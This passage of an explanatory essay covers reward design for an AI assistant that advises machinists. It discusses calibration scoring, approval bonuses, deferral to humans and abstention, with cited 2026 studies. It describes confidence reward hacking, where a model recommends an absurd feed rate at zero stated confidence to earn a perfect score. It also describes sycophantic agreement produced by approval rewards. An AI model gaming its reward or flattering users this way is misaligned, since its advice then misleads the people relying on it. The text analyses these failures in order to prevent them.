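Take the machinist at the mill who raises few false alarms. Of 105 objections, 60 are right, so 640 is wrong with probability 57%. The assistant could reply in several ways:

| Reply | Reward if 640 is wrong | Reward if 640 is right | Average over the 105 objections |
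|---|---|---|---|
| Slow down, 57% sure | 0.82 | −0.32 | 0.33 |
| Slow down, 95% sure | 1.00 | −0.90 | 0.18 |
| Keep 640, 43% sure | −0.18 | 0.68 | 0.18 |
| Keep 640, 95% sure | −0.90 | 1.00 | −0.09 |

The best reply gets a negative reward in 45 of the 105 cases, but its total reward across all 105 is positive. If the machinist is in the office and knows nothing extra, 640 is right 90% of the time, so the best reply is to keep 640 and state 90% confidence.

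Damani and colleagues trained a small model with this reward and compared it with one they rewarded only for right answers. On questions like those in training, the first model was right 62.1% of the time and the second 63.0%. The average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy was 0.03 for the first model and 0.37 for the second. On six unfamiliar sets of questions, the gaps were 0.21 and 0.46. The improvement carried over only in part, so an assistant that is well calibrated in a simulated shop may be less so in a real one. The experiment also didn't include objections from users.

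The reward needs the point for a right answer because, with the Brier score alone, the assistant could recommend a feed of 48,000 mm a minute, state that this has no chance of being right, and get a perfect score. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) call this confidence reward hacking in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, and show that it can arise when models train on ordinary datasets. They prove that the combined reward can't be hacked this way as long as the Brier score doesn't outweigh the point for being right. Replacing the Brier score with a logarithmic score removes this protection, because the logarithmic score's penalties have no limit.

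For the machine shop, developers could more simply ask the assistant for the probability that 640 will break the cutter, whatever it then recommends. The assistant can't choose an easier question, so a proper scoring rule is enough by itself. A separate calculation can compare that probability with the costs, and slow the mill at a 10% risk if a break is expensive enough. This works in training only because developers can simulate what would have happened at 640 even when the assistant slows the mill.

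### How approval and stubbornness distort the reward

Suppose developers also gave the assistant a bonus $b$ whenever the machinist approved of its reply, and that machinists approve whenever it agrees with them. Let $q$ be the probability that 640 is wrong. With honest confidence, slowing down earns $q^2$ on average and keeping 640 earns $(1-q)^2$, a difference of $2q - 1$. Without the bonus, the assistant should slow down when $q$ is above 50%. With it, the threshold falls to

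$$q > \frac{1-b}{2}.$$

With an approval bonus of 0.2, the assistant would slow down at anything above 40%. If approval were the whole reward, it would agree every time, even with a machinist who objects at random from the office. A shop where broken cutters are expensive may want a lower threshold, but it should set that threshold by the cost of a cutter, not by how much people like agreement. The machinist also gives approval before anyone knows whether the cutter would have survived.

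A blanket penalty for changing an answer has the opposite effect. If the assistant loses $b$ whenever it abandons its recommendation, the threshold for changing it rises to $(1+b)/2$. A penalty of 0.2 raises the threshold to 60%, so the assistant would ignore the machinist whose objections are right 57% of the time. The penalty would make no difference with the machinist in the office, because a calibrated assistant would have kept 640 anyway. If an assistant already weighs evidence well, the penalty can only prevent changes that the assistant should have made. The penalty might improve an assistant that gives in to everyone, but better examples would too, and they would also teach it when to give in.

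### Learning from overrides

Training can give an assistant good habits, but the assistant needs the shop's own records to learn about a particular machinist. Each entry should include the type of job, the recommendation, the objection and any reason for it, the feed the machinist used, and what happened to the cutter.

The main difficulty is that the shop sees the result of only one feed rate per cut. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) studies a similar problem in a language model that can pass questions to human experts. The model learns whether its own answer was right only when it passes the question on. If its first few answers to some kind of question happen to be right, it may stop passing on questions of that kind and never get the feedback that would show those answers were lucky.

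Saketos and colleagues' remedy is to start with a deliberately low estimate of the model's accuracy and raise it as evidence accumulates. In a run of 1,000 questions, their formula treats a model that has answered three out of three correctly as if it were right only 5% of the time, and one that has answered 30 out of 30 correctly as if it were right 74% of the time. The system therefore consults experts often at first, though less often when many questions are already waiting for them. Because Saketos and colleagues assume that the experts are always right, their method can help an assistant decide when to doubt its own answer but not a machinist's.

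An assistant may be unsure how reliable the expert is. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Montreuil, Dang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for settings where the available experts change and the system gets feedback only on the choice it made. Mou and colleagues note that a system that rarely defers can't detect when a tired expert has recovered, and suggest deferring occasionally to check.

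In the machine shop, the equivalent is the kind of randomised trial suggested earlier, limited to jobs where a break would harm nobody, with only one bracket run at 640 before the shop slows down. The objections to be tested have to be chosen at random, because a machinist would probably pick the ones they feel least sure about, which would make their objections look worse than they are.

The shop can run fewer trials on expensive jobs if it corrects for the different trial rates afterwards. Suppose it tries 640 after 50 of 100 objections on cheap brackets, and 5 cutters break. It also tries 640 after 10 of 100 objections on expensive castings, and 3 cutters break. Adding up the trials gives 8 breaks in 60, or 13%. But each bracket trial represents two objections and each casting trial represents ten, so the better estimate is that 640 would break about 10 + 30 = 40 cutters if tried after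 all 200 objections, or 20%. To make this correction possible, the assistant has to log the chance of a trial for each objection.

Even then, there will be few trials for any one machinist on one type of job. Suppose 20% of objections across the shop prove right, and a new machinist has been right in 4 out of 5 trials on titanium. Five trials are too few to support an estimate of 80%. A standard precaution is to add some imaginary trials at the shop's usual rate, which affect the estimate less as real trials accumulate. Adding 20, with 4 of them right, makes the estimate 8 out of 25, or 32%. Once the machinist has been right in 40 out of 50 trials in total, it rises to 44 out of 70, or 63%.

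A hospital, which can't ignore a nurse's worry, can send a doctor every time and record what the doctor finds.

Such records also show each worker's mistakes. Mou and colleagues warn that managers could use them to monitor individuals, and recommend using them only to decide whether to defer. Without that restriction, workers may resist, as somebody at the detergent factory did by covering a camera with a sticker. Machinists who expect the records to count against them may stop objecting, or turn the dial without saying why.

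### What the assistant should say

The assistant's best first reply is often to ask what cue the practitioner noticed, because it can use the answer to decide whether to defer. Even a short question such as "Did it start at the thin wall?" separates cases that looked the same. Training should apply a small penalty for each question, or the assistant will learn to ask before every cut.

If the assistant still disagrees, it should say so once, in its first sentence. In *Pushback in a Haystack*, models disagreed indirectly and mixed in affirmation, and readers often missed the disagreement. Replies in Hindi and Yoruba were more indirect than those in English, German or Chinese. A clearer reply to the machinist would be, "I'd still run this at 640, because the cutter is new. But I can't hear the cut, and if the noise started before you reached the thin wall, I'd slow down. It's your call." Repeating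 the disagreement after the machinist has decided would add no evidence.

When the assistant says what would change its mind, the machinist has something to check. Developers can also test whether the assistant follows through. In the simulated shop, they could add a later message reporting that the noise did start before the thin wall. If the assistant's stated probability doesn't change, its offer to reconsider was empty, and training should penalise it.

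### When the assistant gives no advice

An assistant that has no good basis for a view can say so instead of guessing. Tan and colleagues describe a way to reward this, from earlier work by Kalai and colleagues. A right answer scores 1, abstaining scores 0, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$. The assistant then scores best on average if it answers only when it is more than $t$ sure. With $t$ at 75%, a wrong answer loses 3 points, and an assistant that is 57% sure should abstain.

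Giving abstention a fixed score of zero has the same flaw as rejection learning, because it ignores how well the machinist would set the feed without advice. Developers could instead score abstention by the result of the machinist's own choice, as in learning to defer. The assistant would then abstain more often with a good machinist than with a poor one, even if it were equally unsure in both cases.

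Abstaining also affects how people treat the advice they do get. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, October 2026) reports an experiment on this. The final sample of 455 people made eight decisions about personal finance, such as choosing a credit card. They chose an option, saw a message from an AI adviser, and could then change their choice. For one group, the adviser commented on every decision. The other group was told that it would advise only when its input seemed helpful, and on two of the first six decisions, picked at random, it displayed "No advice available." On the last two decisions, both groups received good advice.

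The 115 people who rated their own financial skill most highly accepted the advice 53.3% of the time if the adviser had sometimes abstained, and 38.2% of the time if it had always advised. The others accepted it 68.1% of the time with abstention and 73.4% without, a difference that could be due to chance. The self-described experts also ended up with better final answers, though this result was exploratory.

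Abstention seems to have kept these people from losing patience rather than made them more receptive to advice. When their first choice was poor, both groups accepted advice at about the same rate before any abstention (60.6% and 56.7%). Afterwards, the rate was 67.2% with abstention and 41.4% without, although the advice had been sound throughout.

Wolczynski and colleagues attribute this to the effort of weighing up advice. Self-described experts rated that effort at 2.1 on a five-point scale when the adviser sometimes abstained, compared with 2.6 when it didn't, while other participants reported no difference. But the researchers estimate that the reduced effort raised acceptance by only about 2.3 percentage points, so it doesn't explain most of the 15-point difference. The comparison may also make abstention look better than it is. Where the adviser abstained for one group, it recommended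 a different option to the other group that was sometimes no better than the person's own choice, and anyone might tire of such recommendations.

The effect of abstention did not detectably depend on how good people were at the decisions. A machinist who doesn't want recommendations on routine brackets may be more willing to listen when the assistant does give one, so it is reasonable to respect that preference. But the preference isn't evidence that they set the feed well, and the assistant should still judge that from their record. An apprentice may want a recommendation on every job, and the assistant has little reason to withhold it.
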